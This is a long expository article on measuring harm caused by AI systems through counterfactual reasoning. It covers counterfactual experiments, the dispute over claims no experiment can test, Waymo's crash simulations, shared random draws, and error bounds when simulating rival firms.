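Researchers can also leave a variable as it is and change only the value one mechanism receives. Raghavan and Bareinboim's example is an AI that issues speeding tickets from traffic video. A government audit team suspects it of penalizing some car colours. The AI might react to the colour itself, or pedestrians and other drivers might react to a red car in a way that changes its speed. Only the AI's own reaction to colour would be unfair.

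If the team gave drivers cars of random colours, it would measure both effects combined. To separate them, it needs the share of drivers who would get a ticket if the AI saw a red car travelling at the speed it would have had if it were blue. No set of ordinary experiments can determine this share, because unrecorded obstacles on the road affect both the car's speed and how the video looks.

The team can use video-editing software to measure how much a car's colour itself affects whether the AI issues a ticket. It films blue cars, recolours some of them red, and passes the clips to the AI. Recolouring doesn't change the cars' speeds. If the AI issues tickets for 10% of the unedited clips and 13% of the recoloured ones, the colour itself adds 3 percentage points to the ticketing rate.

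This works because the car's colour reaches the AI only through the pixels, which the team can change without affecting anything on the road. If the edit left visible traces, the AI might react to them, which could spoil the result. The team also has to assume that people who drive blue cars are otherwise like other drivers, or the figure applies only to them.

In another of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, two models read the same college application, one for admission and one for a scholarship. The college wants to know whether applicants who were admitted without a scholarship would still have been denied one if the scholarship model had perceived them as another race. Researchers can test this by giving the two models copies of the application with names that suggest different races. In 1,000 simulations, models trained to satisfy ordinary experimental measures of fairness still discriminated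 noticeably about half the time, while models trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always met the requirement.

The method would fail if a clerk first summarized the application and both models read the summary. The clerk would have to write two summaries, one for the admission model and one for the scholarship model, each with a different name in mind, and having already read the application once would affect the second summary. Whether an experiment can test a claim therefore depends on how the organization passes information around, as well as on the claim.

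### A doctor who decides before seeing the AI's advice

People's intentions can carry information that their files do not. In a simulation by Raghavan and Bareinboim, a judge in a drug court assigns offenders to counselling or peer support. Under the judge's own decisions, 75% of high-risk offenders and 25% of low-risk ones stay out of trouble for three months. In an ordinary trial, the better treatment keeps 60% of each group out of trouble. But if researchers record the judge's intended decision before they randomize, they find that doing the opposite would keep 75% of low-risk offenders out of trouble. Raghavan and Bareinboim chose the numbers to illustrate the point, but they are right that a trial that ignored the judge's intentions would have missed this.

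The same idea can help a hospital judge whether its AI does harm by advising doctors to send patients home. Suppose a doctor reads each patient's file and records a provisional decision. The AI produces advice on every patient, but a random draw determines whether the doctor sees it. She then makes her final decision, and a month later the hospital checks whether the patient has become seriously worse.

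In this example, doctors planned to admit 2,000 patients whom the AI would send home. They see the AI's advice for half of these patients, and they follow it in 400 cases and keep to their plan in the other 600. We ignore chance differences between the two halves to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Response to the advice | Patients in each half | Became worse, advice shown | Became worse, advice hidden |
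|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor keeps to her plan | 600 | 60 | 60 (inferred) |
| Doctor switches | 400 | 60 | 40 (inferred) |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 100 |

When the advice stays hidden, the hospital sees only the total of 100 bad outcomes, because it can't tell which doctors would have switched. The other two figures in that column depend on the assumption that the advice affects a patient only through the decision to admit. If so, the advice made no difference to the 600 patients whose doctors kept to their plans, and the 60 of them who became worse would have done so without it. The random draw makes the two halves alike, so 60 of the 100 bad outcomes in the half with hidden advice were also among patients whose doctors would have kept to their plans. The other 40 were among patients whose doctors would have switched.

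The experiment therefore shows that the AI did not harm any of the 600 patients. For each of the other 400, it shows that the doctor sent the patient home but would have admitted him without the AI's advice. It also shows that the advice raised the rate of bad outcomes among these 400 from 10% to 15%.

The trial doesn't show which patients the advice harmed. Of the 60 who became worse after a switch, at least 20 would have done well in hospital, because only 40 of the 400 would have become worse there. All 60 might have done well there, if those 40 were other patients. The probability that any one of the 60 would have done well without the AI is therefore between one third and 1. Recording the provisional decisions lowers the upper bound on the number harmed from 120 to 60, while the lower bound stays at 20.

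All this assumes that the provisional decision is the one the doctor would have made without the AI. A doctor who expects advice may read the file less carefully, and one who has just written down a decision may be reluctant to change it. The hospital can check part of this by looking at how often doctors change their minds when the advice stays hidden. If they often do, the provisional decisions are a poor record of what they would have decided without the AI. The hospital could also add a group of doctors who get no advice and record nothing beforehand, which would show whether the procedure itself alters decisions. The assumption that advice works only through the decision to admit could also be wrong, for example if doctors who disagree with the AI order extra tests.

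Even a perfect record of a doctor's unaided decision shows only what she would have done on that occasion without the AI's advice. If months of working with the AI have weakened her judgement, that decision is a poor guide to what would have happened in a hospital that never bought the system. The experiment measures the effect of one piece of advice, so comparing the hospital with one that never had the AI requires other evidence.

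### The common limit

In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim give an algorithm that computes counterfactual quantities from counterfactual data as well as from ordinary trials and records. They also prove that if a claim is not realizable (cannot be sampled directly) even for researchers who can intervene on every arrow in the causal diagram separately, then its probability cannot be computed from any combination of realizable data. The proof assumes that the diagram is known but assumes nothing about the form of the functions relating the variables.

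Identifiability and realizability have been described as a duality, in which a claim is identifiable if and only if it is realizable in principle. "In principle" includes experiments that may be impossible in practice. Suppose a drug affects both the heart and the skin, and no hidden cause affects both. Researchers can find the probability that a patient's heart would do well with the drug and her skin would do well without it by multiplying the results of two ordinary trials. To sample that outcome directly, they would have to expose her heart to the drug but not her skin, which may be impossible. If the heart and skin do share a hidden cause, multiplying no longer works, and that direct experiment is the only way to get an exact answer.

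Recording choices and editing inputs cannot determine the exact share of people harmed by an AI without a further assumption, but the new data can still narrow the bounds. Suppose 40% of the people who choose option A do badly on it, and an experiment with recorded choices shows that 30% of the same group would do well on B. Then, of the people who chose A and did badly, at most 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% would have done well on B. The lower bound is zero, since the 30% might all be people who also did well on A.

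Bounds like these can be enough to act on. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate an addiction programme deciding who gets counselling. They assign a benefit score to each type of participant, depending on whether counselling would help, hurt or make no difference. With an ordinary trial and records, the average benefit over everybody lies between −1.3 and 1.6, so even its sign is uncertain. When they separate participants by whether they would naturally have received counselling, the benefit is between 5.7 and 11.6 for those who would have gone without it, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would have received it. The programme should therefore reverse its usual assignments.

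Since counselling is a choice between two options, the subtraction formula could have given the outcome rates for both groups from a trial and records. But the programme would still have to record a new participant's natural assignment to find out which group they belong to before acting. Recording it also removes the need to assume that the trial and the records describe the same people.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study how to choose among such interventions. Their method discards those that cannot improve on the others and always keeps at least one that is best. Researchers using it must state which interventions they can perform, because a counterfactual may have a precise mathematical definition even when nobody can carry out the experiment.

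### The dispute over claims beyond reach

An experiment cannot reach the joint claim at the centre of a harm judgement, and researchers disagree about whether to use such claims at all. The statistician Philip Dawid argued against using them in 2000. According to De Lara's *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), Dawid called them "metaphysical" and wanted to limit causal analysis to the effects of interventions. He worried that conclusions might come from the notation rather than the data, because nobody can observe a counterfactual or check the assumptions behind it.

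An analyst who followed Dawid would report only that each of the two treatments has an 80% survival rate. This seems to be enough for a patient who has to pick one and knows nothing else, because her chance of survival is the same with either. It is less satisfactory for the family of a patient who died of an allergic reaction to treatment 2. They want to know whether she would have lived without it, and the analyst could tell them only that half of untreated patients survive.

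Shpitser and Pearl reply that formal analysis of counterfactuals is the only way to find out which ones are testable and what assumption would make the others testable. Later results show that Dawid's objection was too broad, since researchers can sample how people would fare under an option they would have refused. But Raghavan and Bareinboim's theorem confirms that no experiment can establish whether the same person would die with a treatment and live without it.

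Sarvet and Stensrud, who have written about harm in personalized medicine, would also avoid joint claims. One definition that avoids them counts a treatment as harmful if doctors can identify beforehand a group of patients who do worse on average with it. By this definition, neither treatment is harmful as long as nobody can detect the allergy, because both raise the average survival rate. Once an allergy test exists, treatment 2 counts as harmful to the allergic patients.

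The idea that a new test could make an old treatment harmful is reasonable for a doctor choosing a treatment, since she can only act on differences she can detect. But it is not reasonable when judging past deaths, because the allergic patients died of the treatment whether or not a test existed.

Mueller and Pearl defend joint claims as a guide to decisions. Their example of a drug that harms some men but no women shows that trial results alone can mislead. But the decision in it doesn't need a joint claim, only facts about groups that an experiment can sample. A hospital could ask people whether they would choose the drug and then randomize who gets it. It would find that men who refuse the drug all die if they get it, and that men who choose it all die if they don't, so men should have their choice. Women who choose the drug also all die without it, but women who refuse it do better with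 it, so every woman should get it.

The case for joint claims is stronger when people care about how a result comes about. Treatments 1 and 2 have equal survival rates, but someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one will prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues' penalty for harm reflects this reasonable preference, which courts and regulators often share. But to apply it, courts and regulators need to know the share of patients killed, which the survival rates don't determine.

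De Lara suggests keeping fixed whatever experiments can test and having the analyst declare, as a separate choice, how one person's outcomes in the two worlds are related. In his example, a person's health score varies around an average that depends on the dose of a drug, 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5. If people keep their rank when the dose changes, she would have scored 6.9 at dose 6. If the ranks reverse, she would have scored 12.6. In a third model, where the two scores are only partly related, she would have scored 8.0 on average. All three models predict the same results for any trial.

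In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) generalize this with a mathematical framework in which the modeller decides how much the two worlds have in common, from nothing to everything. They observe that the standard causal models share as much as possible between worlds by definition. The same range of choices applies to a treatment that raises survival from 50% to 80%.

| Declared relation between the two worlds | Alice's score at dose 6 | Share of patients killed who would have lived |
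|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the same rank | 6.9 | 0 |
| Partly related | 8.0 on average | between 0 and 10% |
| Unrelated | 9.7 on average | 10% |
| Ranks reverse | 12.6 | 20% |

The top row is correct for treatment 1 and the "unrelated" row is correct for treatment 2, so an analyst would need to know how each drug works to choose the right row. De Lara notes that the popular models which add random noise to an average response always preserve rank. Anyone who uses one has therefore already chosen the top row, perhaps without realizing it.

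Declaring the choice is an improvement because it makes the choice visible, but it doesn't make the choice right. The maker of treatment 2 could declare that ranks stay the same and report no harm, while a claimant could declare that they reverse and report that the treatment kills a fifth of patients. Both would fit the trial perfectly. Unless one of them has independent evidence about the mechanism, a court should hear the whole range of estimates that fit the trial.

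## How a world model simulates the world without the AI

Trial data usually leave a range of answers about what would have happened to one person. A world model gives a single answer, or a single set of probabilities, because its builders have supplied the missing mechanism. The calculation has the same order as in the clinic example, where the patient's outcome narrowed down her age before we switched her treatment. The modeller:

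1. infers the background factors from what happened;
2. replaces the AI's action with something else;
3. keeps the background factors as they were;
4. lets every other person and organization respond to the change;
5. compares the outcomes in the two worlds.

Waymo has done this on a large scale. In 2019 its test cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator in the driver's seat who could take over at any time. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) simulates what would have happened if the operators had left the software in control. The steps are the same as for checking a claim that an AI did harm, except that the simulation adds the AI's behaviour instead of removing it.

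In their hypothetical case, a Waymo car detects a pedestrian near a crosswalk and starts to slow down. The operator can tell that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so she takes over and returns to the original speed. If she hadn't, the software would have slowed the car much more. Would the car behind have hit it?

### Reconstructing what happened

To infer the background factors, the modeller needs a record of the event and a model of what the record leaves out. Waymo's record is unusually good. The car logs its position, speed, acceleration and sensor data, so engineers can rerun the same software from the moment of the takeover.

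The driver behind is harder to reconstruct. Suppose for simplicity that both cars travel at the same speed, the Waymo brakes to a stop, and the car behind can brake equally hard. Both need the same braking distance, but the second car keeps going at full speed until its driver reacts. She avoids a collision if her response time is shorter than the time gap between the cars, say 1.5 seconds. Her response time that morning is a background factor, and the recording contains no information about it because the Waymo never slowed, so she never had to respond. The modeller can only use the response times of drivers in general.

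### Choosing what replaces the AI

For the takeovers, the replacement was Waymo's own software, and Schwall and colleagues used the version that was in the car at the time. Waymo had used these same events to improve later versions, so rerunning them on the newest software could have been misleading.

A modeller who removes an AI can replace it with nothing, a person or a rival's system. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for different drivers in the same car. The researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 conflicts in which one driver had to respond to another's dangerous move. They put either Waymo's software or NIEON, the imaginary driver who is always attentive, in the responding car.

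| Driver of the responding car | Collisions prevented, out of 16 | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| The original human | 0 | 0 |
| NIEON | 10 | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 12 | 93% |

The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions that the human drivers had, two more than NIEON did. It left 7% of the original injury risk, compared with 16% for NIEON, a reduction of a little over half. If the responding car had not been on the road, none of the 16 collisions could have happened, although the driver who caused the conflict might have hit somebody else. A comparison with a rival's robotaxi would presumably give another result, but it would require the rival's software.

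The original drivers are a weak comparison because the sample consists only of fatal crashes, so the software could hardly do worse than they did. A fair comparison with ordinary drivers would also need to include dangerous situations in which people avoided a fatal crash.

The result also depends on which driver the modeller replaces. An earlier study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, covered 72 crashes and replaced one driver at a time. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every collision, which mostly means that it did not make that driver's mistake. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it prevented the collision in 82% of simulations, made it less severe in 10%, and changed little in the other 8%, where another vehicle struck its car from behind.

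The modeller must also choose when the replacement happens. Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, in *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, consider whether a crash would have happened if the driver had been going slower. "Slower" could mean at the speed limit or well below it, and it could apply from just before the crash or from much earlier. They suggest making the smallest change that fits the description. Where there is no clear limit, the modeller could use the most normal behaviour, a mixture of what drivers usually do and what the rules require.

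In the Santa Monica crash, the smallest change favours Waymo. Waymo put an attentive human in "this same situation", which appears to mean a car already travelling at 17 mph when the girl emerged. Koopman's careful driver must take over earlier, for instance at the stop sign where, according to the NTSB, the taxi dropped off its passenger before turning into the street. That driver would have chosen her own speed past the queue of cars, but she would also have reached the girl's crossing point at a different time. At 17 mph a car covers 25 feet per second, so if the driver had pulled away a second later, she would have been 25 feet further back when the girl ran out. Replacing the AI early therefore changes both the driver's caution and the timing that led to the crash. The modeller can estimate how often such a driver would hit a child on that street, but has much less evidence about whether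 she would have hit the girl that morning.

### Keeping chance the same in both worlds

Simulated people behave partly at random, and the random numbers represent the background factors. To keep those factors fixed, modellers use the same random numbers in the worlds with and without the AI. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) matches random numbers in disease models, so that each simulated person gets the same number for the same decision at the same time in the simulations being compared.

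Suppose the risk of infection is 30% without a vaccine and 10% with it. For each person, the computer draws a random number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and the person becomes infected if U is below the risk. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows that using the same U in both worlds sorts people into three groups. Here, people with U below 0.1 catch the disease either way, people with U between 0.1 and 0.3 catch it only without the vaccine, and the rest never catch it. The groups are different if the computer draws a separate U for each world.

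| Infected | Same draw in both worlds | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| In both worlds | 10% | 3% |
| Only without the vaccine | 20% | 27% |
| Only with the vaccine | 0 | 7% |
| In neither | 70% | 63% |

The vaccine lowers infections by 20 percentage points in both columns. Modellers like shared draws because shared draws give a less noisy estimate of this average. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and shared draws usually make the covariance positive. In this example, the variance per person falls from 0.30 to 0.16, so the modeller needs about half as many simulated people for the same precision.

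That is a good reason to share draws when estimating an average. But using one U for both worlds also builds in the no-harm assumption, which produces the zero in the table. A simulator's output can therefore show no harm to individuals because its programmers shared draws to save computing time.

Computers generate random numbers in a fixed sequence determined by a starting value called the seed. Buffalo and colleagues explain why using the same seed in two simulations doesn't ensure that they share draws. Without a vaccine, the first number leads to person 1's infection, the second sets her incubation time, and the third determines whether person 2 becomes infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, she needs no incubation time, so person 2 gets the second number instead of the third. Person 1's vaccination can therefore change whether person 2 falls ill, even though the model contains no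 connection between them. Buffalo and colleagues solve this by calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2".

The modeller then has to decide which events count as the same in both worlds. In an example from Buffalo and colleagues, a patient has a close contact with one health worker in the first world and with a different, equally infectious worker in the second. If the random draw for infection is tied to the appointment, the patient gets the same draw in both worlds. If it is tied to the pair of people, she gets a new draw, and there is no valid answer about what would have happened to her in particular. Buffalo and colleagues insist that this choice is a modelling assumption that nobody can automate. A modeller who replaces an AI adviser with a human one has to make the same choice about the random draws in each consultation.

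There is even more freedom when people have several options. Suppose a model predicts what people with a worrying symptom would do with and without a chatbot's advice.

| | Wait | Phone a nurse | See a doctor | Go to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the chatbot | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Without it | 10% | 20% | 25% | 45% |

One woman used the chatbot and phoned a nurse. To work out what she would have done without it, a programmer could lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and choose the one where a random number falls. With the options in the table's order, the woman's number was between 0.3 and 0.5. Without the chatbot, that whole range is assigned to "see a doctor", so she would certainly have seen one. This is odd, because without the chatbot people see doctors less often and phone nurses just as often. If the programmer had put the nurse first on the line, the woman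 would certainly have phoned the nurse anyway.

Both orders reproduce the table exactly. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) uses a similar example to show that no data can distinguish between them. It proposes a rule called Gumbel-max, which adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. When both worlds use the same random numbers, people switch only to options that have become more likely relative to the one they chose. Under this rule, there is an 80% chance that the woman would have phoned the nurse and a 20% chance that she would have gone to hospital.

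These answers are more sensible, but the rule is still an assumption. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) adopts it because the data alone don't identify the answer. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) suggests choosing the mechanism by a measurable standard instead, such as how noisy its estimate of a treatment's effect is. That works well for averages, but a less noisy answer about the woman is no more likely to be true.

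The same difficulty arises when language models play the simulated people, because they write by drawing one token, or fragment of text, at a time. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) observes that different ways of making these draws give the same distribution of text but counterfactual texts that "may vary substantially". *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) says that reusing the seed isn't enough here either, because the two inputs can differ in length. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes how to run two different language models on the same draws. A modeller could use this method to replace one company's chatbot with another's, if both models were available.

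### Letting other people respond

People may act differently in the simulation even when the background factors are kept fixed. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) models each actor's choice as the result of her information, her way of deciding, and her own random term. When the modeller replaces somebody else's action, the actor's way of deciding and random term stay the same, but she may receive different information and so choose differently.

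Schwall and colleagues first simulate the Waymo's path, keep everyone else's movements as recorded, and check whether any paths overlap with the Waymo's. In the crosswalk example, the path of the car behind might overlap, because that car never slowed down in the recording. A real driver would probably have slowed for a slowing Waymo. Wherever paths overlap, they therefore replace the other person's recorded movements with those of a collision-avoidance model. The model reacts when events depart from what a person would expect, after a delay and within the limits of human braking and steering. They use different models for trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different events, such as a car braking ahead.

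This saves a lot of work, but it biases the check against finding collisions. A simulated response can remove a collision that the first pass found. If the first pass finds no overlap, the simulation includes no responses, so it misses any collision that a response would have caused, such as when a driver brakes for the Waymo and someone else runs into her.

For simplicity, each model driver in the published results also has a single fixed response to a given situation. If the model driver behind the Waymo always responds in 1.2 seconds, she never hits it when the gap is 1.5 seconds. But if one real driver in ten takes longer than 1.5 seconds, a hundred such takeovers would have prevented about ten collisions, and the simulation would count none. Schwall and colleagues mention assigning probabilities to several responses as a possible improvement.

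In one case, Schwall and colleagues had to judge the state of a driver they knew almost nothing about. Late at night, a car was coming towards a Waymo in the wrong lane, and the Waymo's operator took over. In the simulation, the software brakes to a complete stop and the other car hits it at 29 mph. They assumed that the other driver would not have reacted, because the circumstances suggested severe impairment or fatigue. That is plausible, but if the other driver had swerved in time, the simulated collision, one of the eight most serious events in the report, would not have happened.

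### What the comparison found

More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in the simulations. The rest produced 27 contacts that the operators had prevented. The cars also had 20 real contacts, a count that includes another 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Two of the real contacts would have been somewhat worse if the operator had not taken over, so Schwall and colleagues counted them by their simulated outcomes, which gives the published totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. The researchers expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Eight contacts, five of them simulated, were violent enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles.

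A model therefore supplied about 60% of the events in this safety record. It was right to include them, because otherwise the software would have got credit for avoiding collisions that its operators prevented. But the total depends on the assumptions about other drivers. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of the simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some takeovers with no simulated contact might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted. Their task was also easier because they predicted only a few seconds of behaviour, and they say that longer periods are much harder.

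Simulations like these need models of people both to predict how others respond to the AI and to act as the human who replaces it. Waymo's 2026 work has mostly improved the model of the replacement human. Its earlier model, NIEON, mainly covers when an attentive human would react. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver), which also chooses between braking and swerving and keeps updating that choice as the situation changes. ReD runs without human annotation, so it could cover thousands of scenarios, and Waymo has released research code for non-commercial use.

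In the model described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), the simulated driver predicts several paths that the other vehicle might take, and mostly expects it to follow the rules until it visibly breaks them. A measure of surprise builds up if the driver's current plan starts to look bad. When it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan by comparing a limited number of options for their risk of collision, harshness of braking and steering, speed and position in the lane. The predictions and plans both involve random draws, so the same situation can end differently each time. For conflicts in which the car ahead brakes, Schumann and colleagues ran each of 28 starting situations 32 times. This gives a range of human responses, whereas the 2020 report had only one.

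The model was compared with human data on three kinds of conflict. It is a more realistic substitute for the AI, but the other vehicle still follows a fixed course because it is assumed not to react to the simulated driver.

Waymo also says that ReD can represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids the conflict, an ability Koopman found missing from NIEON. Schumann and colleagues' three tests don't establish this. In each, another vehicle creates the conflict by braking, crossing into the driver's lane or failing to yield, and the comparison is about the driver's response. The model builds on earlier work about drivers' behaviour around blocked views, so the extension is reasonable. But Waymo would need to test it on streets with parked cars and children before using it to predict how fast a careful human would have driven past the school.

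### Simulating people and society

Kirfel and colleagues describe a possible future AI system, a counterfactual world simulation model, that would combine camera footage, sound recordings and witness statements into a three-dimensional reconstruction of an event. A user could then ask what would have happened if, for example, a driver had not been speeding, and watch the result. When they wrote in 2023, no single system combined reconstruction with counterfactual simulation.

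They propose several ways to check the reconstruction. Engineers could withhold the footage from one camera and see whether the model can recreate it from the others, or give the model the beginning of a video and compare its prediction with the rest. Skid marks and debris could provide further evidence. These checks are worthwhile, but they test the model only against what happened. A model could pass all of them and still be wrong about how the pedestrian would have reacted to a slower car.

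Kirfel and colleagues also worry about how such a model would fill in people's behaviour. If a teenager was looking at her phone, the model might draw on a stereotype of careless young people and simulate her as reckless in other ways too. The researchers would restrict simulations to behaviour that is reasonable for the person and the place, and show people as plain figures without identifying features. In court, they would let each side rerun the other's simulation with different assumptions. This last proposal seems the most useful, because a jury that sees one realistic animation cannot tell how many others would fit the same evidence.

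Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, try to project the effects of an AI's advice on society as a whole. Their system works entirely in text:

1. A language model reads a user's question and the AI's answer, and lists events that could follow if somebody acted on the advice.
2. It does the same for each of those events, building up a branching network. Each event gets a rating of low, medium or high for likelihood and for severity, and a rough time horizon from days to years.
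3. For the most important events, a language model names the groups that would be affected, such as small business owners or rural communities, and writes down the concerns each group might have.
4. The AI uses these concerns to revise its answer. Developers can also train it on the revised answers, so that it gives safer advice without running the projection each time.

Another language model, acting as judge, rated the revised answers above those of strong competing methods more than 70% of the time on average. The system was also over 20% better at recognizing indirect harm in a set of 100 prompts that seem harmless but could lead to bad consequences. These results show that thinking about consequences improves the answers, but not that the projected events would happen.

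Sun and colleagues checked the projections against real events only once, in a qualitative case study of the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They wrote a prompt in which a car engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily adjusts the engine to pass it. The original AI gave instructions. The system projected an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised against the plan. The prompt left out names and dates so that the language model would not simply recall the scandal, but it described the scheme so closely that a model trained on years of news coverage could easily have recognized it. A better check would use events from after the model's training and include advice that had little consequence.

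They also sorted the errors they found in projected sequences, and 71.6% were causal inconsistencies. They acknowledge that the system does not model uncertainty in how events unfold. Its ratings of low, medium and high cannot provide the probabilities needed to measure expected harm.

Even accurate projections would cover only what happens if someone follows the AI's advice. The system doesn't simulate what the same person would have done without it, so it cannot measure how much of the projected harm is due to the AI. Volkswagen installed its test-detecting software without help from a chatbot. If the engineer in the prompt would have done the same without the advice, then the advice made little difference, even if the system predicted the scandal accurately.

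## How errors about other actors change the harm judgement

Suppose a company releases an AI tool, and 120 incidents follow in the first year. A rival had been working on a similar tool. If only the rival had released its tool, there would have been 110 incidents, because most users would have turned to that one. If neither company had released a tool, there would have been 40.

The number of incidents the company's tool added depends on whether the rival would have released its own tool. Let q be the probability that the rival would have done so. The expected number of incidents without the company's tool is 110q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 70q, so the expected number of added incidents is 120 − (40 + 70q) = 80 − 70q. Suppose also that a regulator allows at most 50 added incidents.

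| Chance of the rival's release (q) | Expected incidents without the tool | Added harm | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | no |
| 0.35 | 64.5 | 55.5 | no |
| 0.5 | 75 | 45 | yes |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | yes |

The added harm equals 50 when q = 30/70, or about 0.43. Two analysts who put q at 0.35 and 0.5 will reach opposite verdicts, even if they agree about everything else. The closer q is to 0.43, the more accurate the model of the rival has to be. If the evidence puts q between 0.7 and 0.9, a more precise estimate would not change the verdict.

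The figure of 45 is an average. The company's tool added 10 incidents if the rival would have released its own, and 80 if not. In a lawsuit, the company would argue for 10 and the claimants for 80, and the rival's internal plans might be the most useful evidence.

Competition authorities face a similar problem when two firms want to merge. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (Li, Mazur and colleagues, 2022) simulates a merger that United and US Airways proposed but never completed. On four routes, only these two airlines offered nonstop flights. A merger would harm travellers on those routes unless another airline, such as American, started nonstop flights in response. The result therefore depends on what the model assumes other airlines would do.

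| Assumption about the other airlines | Expected number starting nonstop flights, per route | Average effect on a traveller |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot change their service | 0 | −$48 |
| Their costs and quality fit their earlier decision not to fly nonstop | 0.1 | −$43 |
| Their costs and quality are typical of similar airlines | 0.5 | −$16 |
| They would be as good as the merging airlines | 2.6 | +$62 |

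The same merger can therefore look harmful or beneficial, depending on the assumption. The last assumption is hard to believe because it also implies a 60% chance that American would have been flying nonstop before the merger, and it wasn't. Li and colleagues prefer the second, whose predictions came fairly close to what rivals did after other mergers.

They also simulate a remedy in which American has to fly nonstop on these routes. The average loss falls only from $43 to $31, because an airline that would lose money on a route is usually a weak competitor there. The figure of 110 incidents in the AI example may be too high for the same reason, since a reluctant rival might have released a worse tool with fewer users. If that tool had led to 80 incidents, the added harm would be 80 − 40q, and the company would meet the limit only if q were at least 0.75.

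### From an error in each world to an error in the effect

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) gives a general bound on the error in an average effect estimated from simulated outcomes. Suppose the outcome always lies between a and b. If the simulated probability that the outcome is at or below any given level is always within e of the true probability, both with and without the AI system, then the estimated average effect is wrong by at most 2e(b − a).

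This is because the average outcome equals b minus the area, from a to b, under the curve showing the probability that the outcome is at or below each level. The simulated and true curves are never more than e apart, and the interval is b − a wide, so the simulated average is wrong by at most e(b − a). The effect is the difference between two averages, so in the worst case, when one is too high and the other too low, their errors add.

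If the number of incidents can range from 0 to 200 and e is 0.05, the error can be as large as 2 × 0.05 × 200 = 20. If the estimated added harm is 45, the true figure could then be anywhere from 25 to 65. The analyst could be sure that it is below 50 only if e were below 0.0125.

After the fact, the company can count the incidents that happened with its tool, so only the simulated baseline can be wrong, which halves the bound. In the example with one rival, the baseline is either 40 or 110, so an error of e in q changes the added harm by exactly 70e, the most the halved bound allows when a = 40 and b = 110.

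### Many actors and several rounds

Suppose that ten rivals could each release a similar tool, and that the model mispredicts each of them with probability 0.02. The chance of getting all ten right can be as low as 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If the rivals react to one another over five rounds, the model has to make 50 predictions, and the chance of getting them all right can fall to 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

These figures follow the reasoning in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which tracks the overlap between the simulated and true distributions, meaning the probability that the two have in common. If each step's error is at most 2%, each step preserves at least 98% of the overlap. Adding the errors instead would give 20% after one round, 100% after five and an impossible 200% after ten. Addition overstates the total because it also counts new mistakes in simulations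 that have already gone wrong.

The difference is large over long periods. Suppose an AI system does between 0 and 1 units of harm each month, and each month counts 1% less than the one before, so the total cannot exceed 100. With a 2% error per month in predicting what happens next, the older formula allows the total to be wrong by up to 198, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible total. Lobel and Parr's bound is 66. They also construct a case that reaches this bound, which proves that it cannot be improved.

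The rival example can reach its ceiling in the same way. Suppose the model predicts that none of the ten firms will ever release a tool, when each has a 2% chance of doing so in every round. Each forecast for one firm in one round then has a 98% chance of being right, but a single release is enough to raise the baseline to 110 incidents. The true q is 0.18 after one round and 0.64 after five. The model's estimate of the added harm stays at 80, while the correct figure is 67 after one round and about 35 after five. The correct figure drops below the limit of 50 in the third round, so the model's verdict is wrong from then on.

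The joint error is often much smaller than the sum of the errors for each actor. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) studies how far apart two joint distributions can be when the actors are independent and only each actor's error is known. For ten firms, each with an error of 0.02, the joint error is between 0.02 and 0.18. It is 0.18 if the model gives each firm no chance of a release and the true chance is 2%. If the model gives each firm a 49% chance and the true chance is 51%, the joint error is at most 0.02 × √10, or about 0.06. The error is larger in the first case because any release contradicts the model, while a small shift in nearly even odds hardly changes the overall pattern of releases.

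A wrong joint prediction may also have little effect on the harm estimate. If each firm's release would add 7 incidents regardless of what the others did, errors of 0.02 in ten firms' release probabilities could change the expected total by at most 10 × 0.02 × 7 = 1.4 incidents. Errors compound when the harm depends on a combination of choices, such as whether at least one firm releases a tool.

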